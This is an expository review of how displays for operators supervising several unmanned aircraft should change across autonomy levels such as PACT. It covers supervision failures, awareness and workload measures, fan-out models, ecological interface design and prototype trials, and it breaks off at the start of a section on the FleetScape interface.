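# Displays for Supervising Several Unmanned Aircraft at Different Autonomy Levels

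## The operator's task and the levels of autonomy

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, so a person elsewhere, usually on the ground, directs it over a radio or satellite link from a control station, a set of screens and input devices. Armed forces use these aircraft to watch, search and strike, and civil operators use them to survey land, inspect power lines and carry goods. The amount of flying the operator does varies a good deal. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* contrasts two American military aircraft, the Predator, which a pilot on the ground flies with stick and rudder, and the Global Hawk, whose operator has only limited manual control. The Global Hawk operator mostly enters waypoints (positions for the aircraft to pass through) and leaves the control movements to the flight computers.

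Once computers hold height, heading and speed, an aircraft no longer needs, in principle, a whole crew to itself. One person can give four aircraft their waypoints, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong. In *Introduction*, which opens a NATO research group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) described a single supervisor in charge of several autonomous vehicles as a vision beyond the technology of the day. They expected it to bring a new kind of burden. If an aircraft can depart from the plan without approval, its supervisor has to judge quickly whether the departure was sensible and how it affects the rest of the mission.

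The display is nearly all the supervisor has to go on. What belongs on it depends on the autonomy level, meaning how much of a given task the system does itself and what permission it needs from the operator. (Many writers call this the "level of automation".)

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this way of working supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed, while software does the continuous control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan stress in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the person's contact with the process is intermittent and always runs through a computer. Olson and Wuennenberg describe two such computers. One takes in the operator's goals, such as a new height, and displays the system's status. The other turns those goals into commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces.

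Thomas Sheridan, the American engineer whose model most of this literature uses, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. An operator with four aircraft searching a coastline, for example, plans by cutting the coast into strips and choosing altitudes, and teaches by entering the plan into the system. The operator then monitors the search, intervenes when cloud blocks one camera, and learns to leave more margin for weather next time. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, add that the amount of monitoring and intervening depends on the quality of the planning and teaching, so a careless plan creates extra work later. The roles follow a rough order with one aircraft but overlap with four. While the operator is sending one aircraft below the cloud, nobody is monitoring the other three.

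Software can take over some of the operator's functions and leave others alone. Five of them matter most here:

- Flight path control keeps each aircraft on its heading, height and speed.
- Route planning chooses the waypoints.
- Task allocation settles which aircraft does which job, a question that never comes up with a single aircraft.
- Image analysis picks out vehicles, people or buildings in the camera pictures.
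- Weapon release is the decision to fire and the firing itself.

An aircraft may fly its route without help and still depend on a person for every decision to fire. Olson and Wuennenberg give a civil example in which an aircraft reports its position automatically but leaves collision avoidance to the operator, because the traffic alarms are not reliable enough. A designer therefore learns little from the word "autonomous" without knowing which function it refers to.

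### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. It ranks the possible divisions of labour between person and computer from 1 to 10. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. Levels 7 to 9 differ in how much it tells the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

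A single number of this kind combines the narrowing of options, the authority to act and the duty to report, and it applies to the task as a whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed instead to split the work into four classes of function (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision), and to let designers choose a level for each class, from fully manual to fully automatic. The coastline search, for example, could combine levels that no single number describes well. Gathering information might be highly automated, with cameras that sweep by themselves. Analysis might be partly automated, with software that marks possible boats for the operator to confirm. The operator alone might decide which boat deserves a closer look, and the nearest aircraft might then fly there by itself. Cummings and colleagues doubt that even four classes are enough, and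 mention a later proposal to divide each class into sub-tasks with their own levels.

The rest of this section uses a more compact British scale, PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). It came out of the Cognitive Cockpit, a Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, sets out the scale in full. It has three modes (commanded, assisted and automatic), and the assisted mode is divided into four levels named after army terms for kinds of support. The scale assumes a pilot in a cockpit, but its logic does not require the pilot to be on board. The examples below all use the same invented event, in which the operator has four aircraft in the air and a newly detected missile site lies across the route of aircraft 2.

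| PACT level | What the computer does | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Holds full authority and does the task | The operator spots the missile site on the map and draws a new route by hand |
| 1, At Call | Advises only on request | Holds full authority and asks for advice when it would help | The operator presses a button for a suggested route, and one appears |
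| 2, Advisory | Advises without a request | Accepts the advice or not, and carries out the action | A suggested route appears unprompted, and the operator enters it |
| 3, In Support | Advises, then acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | The route appears with an "approve" button, and aircraft 2 keeps to its old route until the operator presses it |
| 4, Direct Support | Advises, then acts unless the operator revokes the action | Can revoke | The route appears with a countdown, and aircraft 2 turns at zero unless the operator cancels |
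| 5, Automatic | Acts with full autonomy | Monitors and can interrupt | Aircraft 2 turns onto a new route, and the operator can break in |

PACT corresponds only roughly to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. PACT's In Support level matches level 5, and Direct Support matches level 6. Automatic has no exact equivalent, but it is below level 10 because the pilot can always interrupt.

Taylor and colleagues used what they called contracts to set PACT levels for individual tasks. Before the flight, the pilot assigns each task a default level and agrees the conditions under which that level may change. One task in their demonstration was releasing chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar. The default level for this task was Automatic. If less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could drop to Direct Support, Advisory or Commanded, but not to In Support or At Call. The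 pilot could also change levels in flight, by voice, by touch screen or with switches on the throttle and stick. Researchers call automation adaptive when the system changes the autonomy level and adaptable when the operator does, and PACT allows for both. Because the pilot agrees the rules beforehand, the contract is meant to keep authority with the pilot even when the system changes the level. However, an hour into a mission, a supervisor of four aircraft may not remember what he or she agreed for each task on each aircraft.

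### Consent and exception

The step from In Support to Direct Support changes what happens when the operator does not respond. In Support is management by consent, in which the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Direct Support is management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator stops it, usually within a set time. Both management terms come from Charles Billings, who worked on airliner automation.

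The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a mode of each kind. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, according to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They judge this too short to identify false radar targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly, but say crews still typically left the system in automatic.

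Definitions of management by exception differ on when the operator can intervene. The Patriot operator can veto an action before it happens. In the version that Olson and Wuennenberg apply to collision avoidance, the operator can intervene only after the aircraft begins its manoeuvre, which in PACT terms is closer to Automatic than to Direct Support. Intervening after the action starts may be acceptable for a turn, which is usually reversible, but may be worthless for a missile launch because it cannot be undone.

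Requiring consent also has drawbacks. The operator needs enough information and time to judge the proposal, and Olson and Wuennenberg note that both can be hard to provide under time pressure. Having several aircraft makes this worse. Suppose three aircraft propose new routes within the same 15 seconds and the operator can examine only one. At In Support, the other two keep flying towards the threat until the operator responds, while at Direct Support they turn away on routes that nobody has checked. Which outcome is worse depends on the task, which is a good reason to choose the level task by task.

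### How supervision goes wrong

Much of what follows concerns situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator might perceive that aircraft 3 has 20% of its fuel left, understand that this is too little to finish the search and get home, and anticipate that a stretch of coast will go unwatched in ten minutes.

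Part of this awareness, called system-state awareness, is knowing the automation's current mode, its goal and what it will do next. An operator without it may know where all four aircraft are but not why one of them is turning.

People seldom notice when their awareness fails. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot whose mental picture has begun to differ from reality. The pilot keeps fitting new events into the mistaken picture until one does not fit, and then has to rebuild it quickly, if there is time.

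The out-of-the-loop problem is slow or poor intervention by an operator who has been watching the automation instead of acting. If four aircraft have flown themselves for forty minutes and the navigation on one then fails, the operator has to work out which aircraft is in trouble, where it was heading and what the software has already tried before doing anything useful. Chen and colleagues observe that at the top of the ten-level scale the supervisor has only a vigilance task, which can lead to complacency. Cummings and colleagues also list problems with too little automation, including overloaded memory during routine work under time pressure.

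A mode error is an action that would suit one mode of the system, taken while the system is in another. For example, closing a message box might refuse the proposed route at In Support but only hide the countdown at Direct Support. An operator who believes that aircraft 2 is at In Support closes the box to keep it on its old route, but the aircraft is at Direct Support and turns onto the new route some seconds later. With four aircraft and five functions, the operator has to keep track of twenty separate settings, and a contract may have changed some of them since the operator last looked. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the American aviation regulator's design standard, therefore includes among its minimum requirements that the user be kept informed of the system's operating mode and intent.

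Automation bias means accepting the automation's output without checking it against other information. For example, image software might label a lorry seen by aircraft 4 as a missile launcher, and the operator might approve a strike without opening the picture from aircraft 1, which shows the same lorry from the side with nothing on its back. Operators can show this bias without being lazy, because software that is usually right gives them a sound reason to stop checking, and those with several aircraft have little time to check anyway.

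### Measuring awareness and workload

Experimenters mostly test awareness by asking questions. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they stop a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Which aircraft has the least fuel?" or "Which will reach its target next?" They score the answers against the true state of the simulation. The result is objective, but Nguyen and colleagues object that the freeze disrupts the task and is hard to arrange outside a simulator, and that the questions may test memory more than awareness. Cummings and colleagues add that people who expect questions may behave differently.

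SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, relies on the operator's own judgement after the trial. In its short form the operator rates three things, usually from 1 to 7: the demand that the situation made on attention (D), the supply of attention available (S) and the understanding achieved (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

Having operators rate their own awareness is quick and cheap and does not interrupt the task, but it relies on them knowing what they missed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people with poor awareness may not realise it, that they forget their bad spells more readily than their good ones, and that those who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good.

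The SART formula can also make the two measures disagree. An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5 scores 4. If more automation lowers the demand rating to 3 and the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 7, even though the operator reports no better understanding. A SAGAT test of the same two sessions could easily show no change, or even a fall if the operator had stopped following the details. A higher SART score is therefore weak evidence that operators know more, because they may only have felt less stretched.

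Workload, meaning the effort a task demands relative to what the person can give, is also usually measured by self-report. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, the person also compares these six in pairs to set the weight of each in the overall score, but many experimenters skip that step and take a plain average. The Bedford scale asks how much spare capacity the person had for other tasks. A short series of yes-or-no questions (could you complete the task, was the workload tolerable, was it satisfactory?) leads to a rating from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (the person had to abandon the task). Self-report is less of a problem for workload than for awareness, because people can usually feel that they are overloaded but feel nothing when they miss a fact.

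## Theory: what information each autonomy level calls for

In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, White (2001) argued that the way an operator and an unmanned combat aircraft (UCAV) share decisions dictates how much information they exchange, what type it is and how the system communicates it. How they share decisions depends on politics as well as on how capable the software is. Two identical aircraft may need different displays if one government lets the software release a weapon and another requires a person to approve the release.

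Armed forces also want flexibility, so White called for a command interface that could work at varying levels of autonomy, with an operator who works in concert with the aircraft and does more than send orders and receive data. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) mentions that QinetiQ later demonstrated an operator in a fast jet controlling several aircraft that organised themselves. White's argument is one of principle, though, so a designer has to go through the levels one at a time to derive a display from it.

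### From the level to the display

At Commanded, the bottom level of PACT, the display supplies controls and raw data. For flight path control, the data are attitude (the aircraft's tilt), height and airspeed. Olson and Wuennenberg explain that a manual controller compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. A remote pilot also lacks peripheral vision and the feel of the aircraft moving, so the instruments have to make up for both. Nobody can realistically do this for four aircraft at once. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier experiments on supervising several vehicles, they found that every research team had left motion control to an autopilot. The Commanded level is still used for other functions. An operator who plans routes by hand needs raw data on fuel, positions, terrain and threats, but doesn't need an airspeed dial.

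At the next two levels, At Call and Advisory, the display also has to show options and the reasons for them. At Call software gives advice only when asked, so the display needs to show the operator that help is available for the current problem. Advisory suggestions arrive unasked, perhaps in the middle of other work, so they have to make sense quickly. The operator still carries out the action at both levels, and without the reasons can only copy a suggestion or ignore it. An operator who knows that a route bends to stay 5 km from a missile site, for example, can adjust it sensibly.

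Operators also need information when they enter a plan. Olson and Wuennenberg report that people have particular trouble noticing when automation does more than they expected, for example when a change to the horizontal route also alters the climb. They want the display to highlight every change an input will cause and to make checking easy right after entry, because an error missed in the first check is hard to spot later.

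At the In Support level, the suggestion becomes a request for approval, so the operator now needs evidence and a deadline. The evidence matters more than it did for advice because approval starts the action directly, removing the manual step in which the operator might have caught a mistake. The deadline usually comes from the situation rather than the software. For example, approving a turn achieves nothing once the aircraft has passed the turning point. The request should also make clear that nothing changes unless the operator answers.

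At Direct Support the operator needs a notice of the coming action, a countdown and a veto, and the notice has to reach someone who is looking at another aircraft. It should also explain the result of a veto, such as the aircraft staying on its old route towards the threat. Olson and Wuennenberg suspect that this level may demand more of the operator than consent does, since the operator has to recognise what the system is doing, work out why and find a way to intervene.

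At the Automatic level, the operator judges whether the software is achieving its goal. The useful information is progress towards the goal, the limits within which the software works, and anomalies, meaning departures from what the operator had reason to expect. Olson and Wuennenberg rank the system's mode and targets above attitude and airspeed at this level. They are unsure what, if anything, to show an operator who cannot override the system. This difficulty does not arise in PACT, because the operator can always intervene. An item therefore belongs on the screen if it could change the operator's decision about whether to intervene.

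As the autonomy level rises, the display needs less raw flight data, but it must add the reasons and expected results that a manual pilot carries in his or her own head. Transparency is how far a display reveals the automation's plans, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. If the level can change in flight, the display must also show the current level. Olson and Wuennenberg make this point about collision avoidance that the operator can choose to delegate to software. The operator must be able to see whether the software has taken over the task and when it can no longer perform it.

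The display must also keep data for the lower autonomy levels easy to access. When aircraft 2 drops from Automatic to Commanded, the operator immediately needs its fuel, position and route, but a display with many nested menus may hide all three. Researchers who study airliners call this the keyhole effect.

### One failure at six levels

In an invented example, four aircraft are searching a coast, each in its own strip, when the camera on aircraft 3 fails with 10 km of strip 3 unsearched. The software's best plan gives those 10 km to aircraft 2, which would finish nine minutes late and land with 15% of its fuel instead of 25%. Aircraft 2 will reach the best turning point in 90 seconds.

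| PACT level | Who reassigns the strip | What the display has to show | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | The operator, by hand | Camera status of each aircraft; searched and unsearched coast; position and fuel of the other three | Draw a new route for any aircraft |
| 1, At Call | The operator, after asking for advice | A sign that advice is available; on request, the possible plans with their delays and fuel costs | Ask, compare, enter a plan |
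| 2, Advisory | The operator, after an unrequested suggestion | The recommended plan, the reason for choosing aircraft 2, and the next-best plan | Enter the plan, change it or ignore it, then check the entry |
| 3, In Support | The software, once the operator approves | A request with the last pictures from the failed camera, the new route, the delay and the fuel cost; the 90-second deadline; a warning that strip 3 stays unsearched without an answer | Approve, refuse or edit |
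| 4, Direct Support | The software, unless the operator vetoes | An audible notice that aircraft 2 will take over strip 3; a countdown; what a veto would leave undone | Veto, or let the countdown run |
| 5, Automatic | The software | A record of the change; expected finishing time and fuel against their limits; a warning if aircraft 2 will use its reserve | Break in and reassign |

The map of searched coast and notice of the camera fault are useful at every autonomy level. An operator at Automatic who never learns of the fault may later send aircraft 3 to inspect a boat that its camera cannot show.

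*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a river-rescue system that the researchers were developing with firefighters and other emergency workers. It expresses autonomy as permissions for individual decisions, such as whether the software may pick a replacement aircraft by itself while tracking a victim. Each decision comes with a rationale and the information behind it, so the software can explain the decision when the operator asks. An operator who disagrees can watch that aircraft more closely or withdraw the permission.

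People also need to be able to give the aircraft information. In one of their scenarios, an aircraft finds a person in the river and decides whether to call for a flotation device by comparing the delivery time with the rescue boat's arrival time. The people on the boat may know that they will be late, and the incident commander may see from the pictures that branches would stop the device from reaching the victim. The aircraft can use these facts only if the interface has somewhere to enter them. A display derived only from what the operator needs to know would have no such place, which is a practical reason for White's insistence on working in concert. Agrawal and colleagues checked their model by applying it to a building fire as well. This shows that the vocabulary fits more than one kind of mission, but not that operators perform better with the resulting displays.

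### How much attention each aircraft leaves

Even a well-chosen display is useless to an operator who has no time to read it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple way of counting that time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT), which they treat more broadly as "interaction effort", is how long the operator takes to restore good performance. The number of robots that one person can handle is the fan-out:

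fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 20. It takes up 20 seconds in every 140, or one seventh of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7.

A higher autonomy level normally lengthens neglect time, but Olsen and Goodrich show that longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A robot that accepted orders as statements in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but its operator might spend even longer writing the statements. Slowing a robot down also lengthens neglect time, with no benefit if the task is to reach a target quickly. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator must remember each one's state and mode.

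A fan-out of seven also leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With the figures above, four aircraft keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five keep the operator busy 71% of the time, so the prudent limit is four even when nothing goes wrong.

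The first formula assumes that an aircraft gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell observed that aircraft wait, and for different reasons. An aircraft waits while the operator thinks about its problem, which interaction time already covers. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another aircraft, or wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They add the queueing and the unnoticed time together as waiting time (WT):

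fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With 20 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4 aircraft, three fewer than without the delay. Restoring those three through autonomy alone would require doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds. A display that gets the operator's attention sooner might be an easier solution.

They measured the waiting in a simulator, where 12 people each supervised four aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person used one of four schedule displays:

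- a table of times
- a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time cut predicted capacity by 36% with management by exception and by up to 67% in the other conditions. People whose timeline recommended changes had particular trouble in the harder session, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

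The ranking of the displays is weakly supported because only three people used each one. The large share of time attributed to unnoticed problems is better supported, but it is probably an overestimate, because the software assumed that an inactive operator had missed a problem when he or she may have been thinking. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula as an upper bound, not a forecast. Queues also lengthen as aircraft are added, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft does not apply to eight.

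An attentive operator can still miss a veto window. Suppose the operator looks at a panel every 30 seconds, and a 10-second window opens at a random moment. The operator will see it only if it opens in the last 10 seconds before a glance, which is a one-in-three chance. If judging the action takes 4 seconds, the window must open in the last 6 seconds before a glance, and the chance falls to one in five. A 30-second window guarantees a glance, but that glance may come with only a second left. Direct Support therefore requires an alert that draws the operator's eye when the window opens, because a silent countdown on one panel gives the operator much less control than one would expect from a veto.

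Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found average neglect time and interaction time "not rich enough" to predict how a team would behave. Their model uses logged data to estimate four sets of probabilities: how an aircraft's state changes with attention, how it changes without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next aircraft, and which one the operator picks. A simulation then uses all four to predict the effects of a new interface or more autonomy. A display designer has the most influence over the operator's choices, for example by listing the aircraft in order of urgency. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload during supervisory control.

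### Objections to level scales

Some critics would reject the derivation so far because it starts from the autonomy level. The best-known official criticism of this approach is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force reviewed many studies of autonomy levels funded by the Defense Department. It concluded that the studies were not much help in design and were even counter-productive, because they concentrate on the computer at the expense of its collaboration with the operator.

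The task force also objected that levels encourage people to think a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission, when the division of work differs between functions and changes from minute to minute. It warned that programmes focused on reaching the next level tend to neglect the interfaces that let operators confirm that the system is following the mission's priorities. The task force blamed popular versions of Sheridan's scale more than Sheridan himself, because it read his levels as a vocabulary for describing the interaction at a given moment.

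The Defense Science Board proposed replacing them with three views of a design: the people at different ranks who use it, the phases of the mission, and the trade-offs between factors such as performance and staffing. The first matters directly for displays because a pilot and a mission commander watching the same aircraft at the same autonomy level need different information.

PACT's task-by-task contracts address part of this criticism, but not a second objection, that any scale divides a continuous range of arrangements into blocks and treats everything in a block as alike. Image software might discard blurred frames without telling the operator, mark some objects for confirmation and sound an alarm over a few others. No single level describes all three behaviours. A designer who classes the software as Advisory will probably give the operator no way to look through the discarded frames,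 one of which may show the missing boat.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because they do not properly account for interdependence. A level specifies who may act, but not what the person and the machine need from each other for the action to turn out well.

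Defenders reply that designers need a shared vocabulary and that the levels have some predictive value. In pooled experiments, workload fell as automation took over more of a task. In their comparison, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of vehicles one operator could handle. With some automated navigation, and management by consent for mission decisions, an operator could handle four or five. The number rose to between eight and twelve only where navigation or mission decisions had reached management by exception.

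This is modest support. The researchers themselves assigned the levels afterward to studies designed to answer other questions. Those studies mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether control was acceptable. Two of the three highest figures came from missiles and other one-way weapons, which leave little time for any interaction beyond choosing goals. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They question whether the existing performance data can guide design in complex workplaces at all, and why design guidance still relies on a model of doubtful predictive value.

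An autonomy level specifies part of a display, though the critics are right that it cannot specify all of it. Once a designer has set the level for a particular task, it is clear who has to act and what happens if nobody does. This determines the buttons, deadlines and alerts, but not the evidence the operator needs alongside them.

The NATO research group whose report Draper and van Breda introduced kept the idea of levels but described delegation by authority (how far the system may act alone), abstraction (how general the instruction is) and aggregation (how many vehicles it covers). The added dimensions separate cases that PACT treats as the same. For example, "turn to heading 090", given to aircraft 2, and "search this coast", given to all four, can both run at PACT's Automatic level. The display needs to show little more than a heading for the first, but search coverage, task allocation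 and the whole team's fuel for the second.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned their criticism into a design method in *Coactive Design* (2014). The method begins with capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an entity needs to do an activity competently by itself. An entity that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies. A dependency is hard if the joint activity cannot go ahead unless it is met, and soft if help is optional but would improve the result.

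Meeting one dependency can create another. In their example, a blind person who gets a guide dog to help find the way then needs a means of telling the dog where to go. Automation has the same effect. Software that reassigns search strips removes the need to draw routes, but the operator then needs a way to tell it which strips matter.

With this method, an analyst works out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. For the failed camera, the analyst would identify who can do each step of the job and who could help. The aircraft can detect that its camera has lost power, but perhaps not that salt spray has blurred the lens, which a person would see at once. This is a soft dependency, and it means the display should show a recent picture from every aircraft, including those that report no fault. The software can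 calculate which aircraft has enough fuel to take over, but it has no data on the sighting a fisherman has just phoned in near the headland, so the operator needs a way to mark that stretch of coast as urgent. Going through the PACT levels produced neither requirement, because both concern information that only one side has, whoever has the authority to act.

Johnson and colleagues cite as evidence their own entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which 26 teams attempted three simulated disaster tasks. Because the result depends on a team's entire engineering effort, it can show that the method is workable but is weak evidence that it works better than designing by levels.

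### Ecological interface design

In ecological interface design, the designer first analyses what the mission's purpose, the laws of physics and the equipment allow. The display then shows those limits so that the operator can see which actions are possible and find solutions that nobody planned for.

TU Delft's *EID for UAV swarming* explains why this might suit large groups. Most current displays show raw flight data on cockpit-like instruments and leave the operator to work out what the numbers mean for the mission, which is probably impossible with a large swarm. The Delft researchers ask whether an operator could instead directly control mission-level quantities, both for the swarm and individual aircraft.

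A smaller Delft project shows the method in use. van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*, built a tablet display for a surveillance task beyond normal radio range. Some aircraft had to act as relays, passing the signal along a chain, while others filmed the target area. The analysis described the work at five levels, from purpose down to physical detail, and the designers gave each level a form on the map:

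- **Purpose.** Coloured shading marks the areas to watch.
- **Underlying principles.** Circles show what each camera covers, in green, yellow or red according to status, and a vertical tape compares the aircraft's heights and turns red when two are too close.
- **General functions.** Labelled waypoints show the flight plan, and small bars show signal strength.
- **Equipment.** Icons show battery charge, and larger circles show how far each radio reaches.
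- **Physical detail.** The map gives positions, and tapping an aircraft brings up its exact battery voltage.

An operator can see from the radio circles whether a chain of relays will reach the target and where the next relay would have to go. The drawing does not depend on who makes the decision, so the same circles would help an operator place a relay by hand at Commanded or judge the software's proposal at In Support. That makes this kind of display attractive where the autonomy level changes in flight.

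Ten people, half of them experienced with unmanned aircraft, each flew six simulated missions with three to six aircraft. Of the 60 runs, 20 were flawless and seven failed, meaning that participants lost more points for lost contact and aircraft flying too close together than they earned for filming. Participants found the radio circles very useful. They preferred the height tape to a number because they could compare aircraft at a glance. They also used the camera circles to keep aircraft apart, which the designers had not intended. This worked because the required distance between aircraft happened to equal two camera radii, so aircraft were far enough apart if their circles did not overlap. Van Lochem and colleagues did not test a conventional display alongside, so the trial shows what the ecological display lacked but not whether it was better.

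Participants found it very hard to judge when a relay aircraft's battery would run out. When it did, the relay flew home by itself, which broke the chain, and the aircraft beyond it lost contact for long periods. The designers had recognised a safe return home as one of the mission's purposes but left it off the display because the aircraft handled it automatically. They would have caught the omission by working through the PACT levels, since a function at Automatic needs a display of its limits, in this case the minutes left before each relay turns for home.

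## Prototype interfaces tried by operators

The Delft trial showed that the interface lacked a battery display, a fault a designer might also have found without a trial. Other faults are harder to foresee because they depend on how people react when software prompts them for input, interrupts them or continues without their input. Engineers have looked for these faults by building interfaces with several autonomy levels and testing them with operators, mostly pilots and mostly in simulators.

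### Requests from the software

QinetiQ, a British defence research company, developed one such interface in a Ministry of Defence programme that began in 1998. Software agents (programs that pursue goals and coordinate with one another) flew a team of unmanned combat aircraft and divided the operator's tasks among themselves. Baxter and Richards (2010) describe five views for the operator, covering the group, the individual vehicle, the map, the imagery and the messages. FlightGlobal (2006) reported that the control station on the company's test aircraft had four screens. Three showed the overall situation, the sensor pictures, and each aircraft's position, course and system status, respectively. The operator used the fourth to command the group and set autonomy.

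Baxter and Richards distinguish three kinds of goal, and the kind determines what the operator is told. The operator sets user-specified goals, such as searching a valley, and will want to know how far the search has got. The operator leaves delegated goals to the system, so it is useful to report what the system decided. Internal goals are part of the software's own working. If keeping two aircraft apart were an internal goal, reporting every small adjustment would soon bury the important messages.

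The system can also form a goal that needs permission, such as attacking a vehicle it has just found. The agents pursue the goal if the PACT setting for that kind of decision is Automatic, but at In Support they send the operator a request and wait for an answer. Jon Platts, who led the research, told a conference in 2006 that the operator could make an aircraft seek approval for every action, or could let it choose its own targets and keep only the final authority to release weapons. He expected the decisions reserved for people to change with the mission, the campaign and possibly the day. If so, operators can't learn from habit which requests to expect.

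QinetiQ tried the system with operators in a detailed simulated battlefield. The operators felt pressed to answer the system's requests, and rejected them when unsure. They also disliked that the system paused for their answers, although management by consent requires it to.

The rejections are the most useful of these findings. Rejecting feels safe to an operator who has not had time to look, but it may let a real target escape or leave an aircraft circling in a dangerous place. Designers also learn very little from a rejection, because it looks the same in the log whether the operator disagreed or did not understand the question. A high rejection rate could therefore mean poor software or a poor display.

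The redesigned interface showed the operator the evidence before the request. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a picture of a vehicle, and the aircraft needs an answer within 15 seconds of asking. If the picture arrives with the question, the operator has to guess or refuse. If it arrives half a minute earlier, the operator can spend the same 20 seconds on it and may already have a view when the question comes. But some pictures will arrive without a request ever following, and with four aircraft those pictures compete for attention with everything else.

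QinetiQ also tested the interface in flight. A BAC One-Eleven, a small airliner, stood in for one unmanned aircraft, with a crew on its flight deck for safety, and a computer simulated three more. According to Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*, the pilot of a Tornado fighter sent all four to search for simulated moving ground targets. The aircraft organised the search themselves and sent back pictures. Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, a Royal Air Force test pilot, ranked the targets and authorised the attacks. He judged the work no harder than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod.

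The test pilot's remark is encouraging about workload because he was in a fast jet at the time. But it is one pilot's comment after a successful demonstration in which the software left him a narrow task. The flights showed that the link, the agents and the cockpit displays worked together. They are poor evidence of whether a pilot would notice the software proposing the wrong target, which is a harder case.

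*Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a German doctoral thesis on commanding unmanned aircraft from a fighter cockpit, tested software that checked the tasks a pilot assigned, flagged problems and suggested alternatives. In four simulator studies with German Air Force fighter pilots, this approach could improve the pilots' detection of system errors, but it took longer than having the software propose the tasks. A likely reason for both results is that pilots had to form their own plan first, which took time but gave them something to compare with the software's suggestions. Dudek concludes that designers should choose between the two approaches case by case. The extra time matters more with several aircraft, because longer interactions reduce the fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can control.

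The pilots could assign tasks with touchscreen buttons, touchscreen gestures or voice commands, or by looking at an object and pressing a button. The best method depended heavily on the situation, so Dudek recommends offering several.

### Moving between modes

QinetiQ's operators mostly answered questions. An operator may also need to take over an aircraft, change its route and hand it back, and can lose track of who is flying which aircraft at any of these steps. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface built around these transitions for drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset that displays a three-dimensional miniature of the site, called the Sandtable, in the real room. It shows the buildings, the inspection points, the surfaces scanned so far and a small model of each drone.

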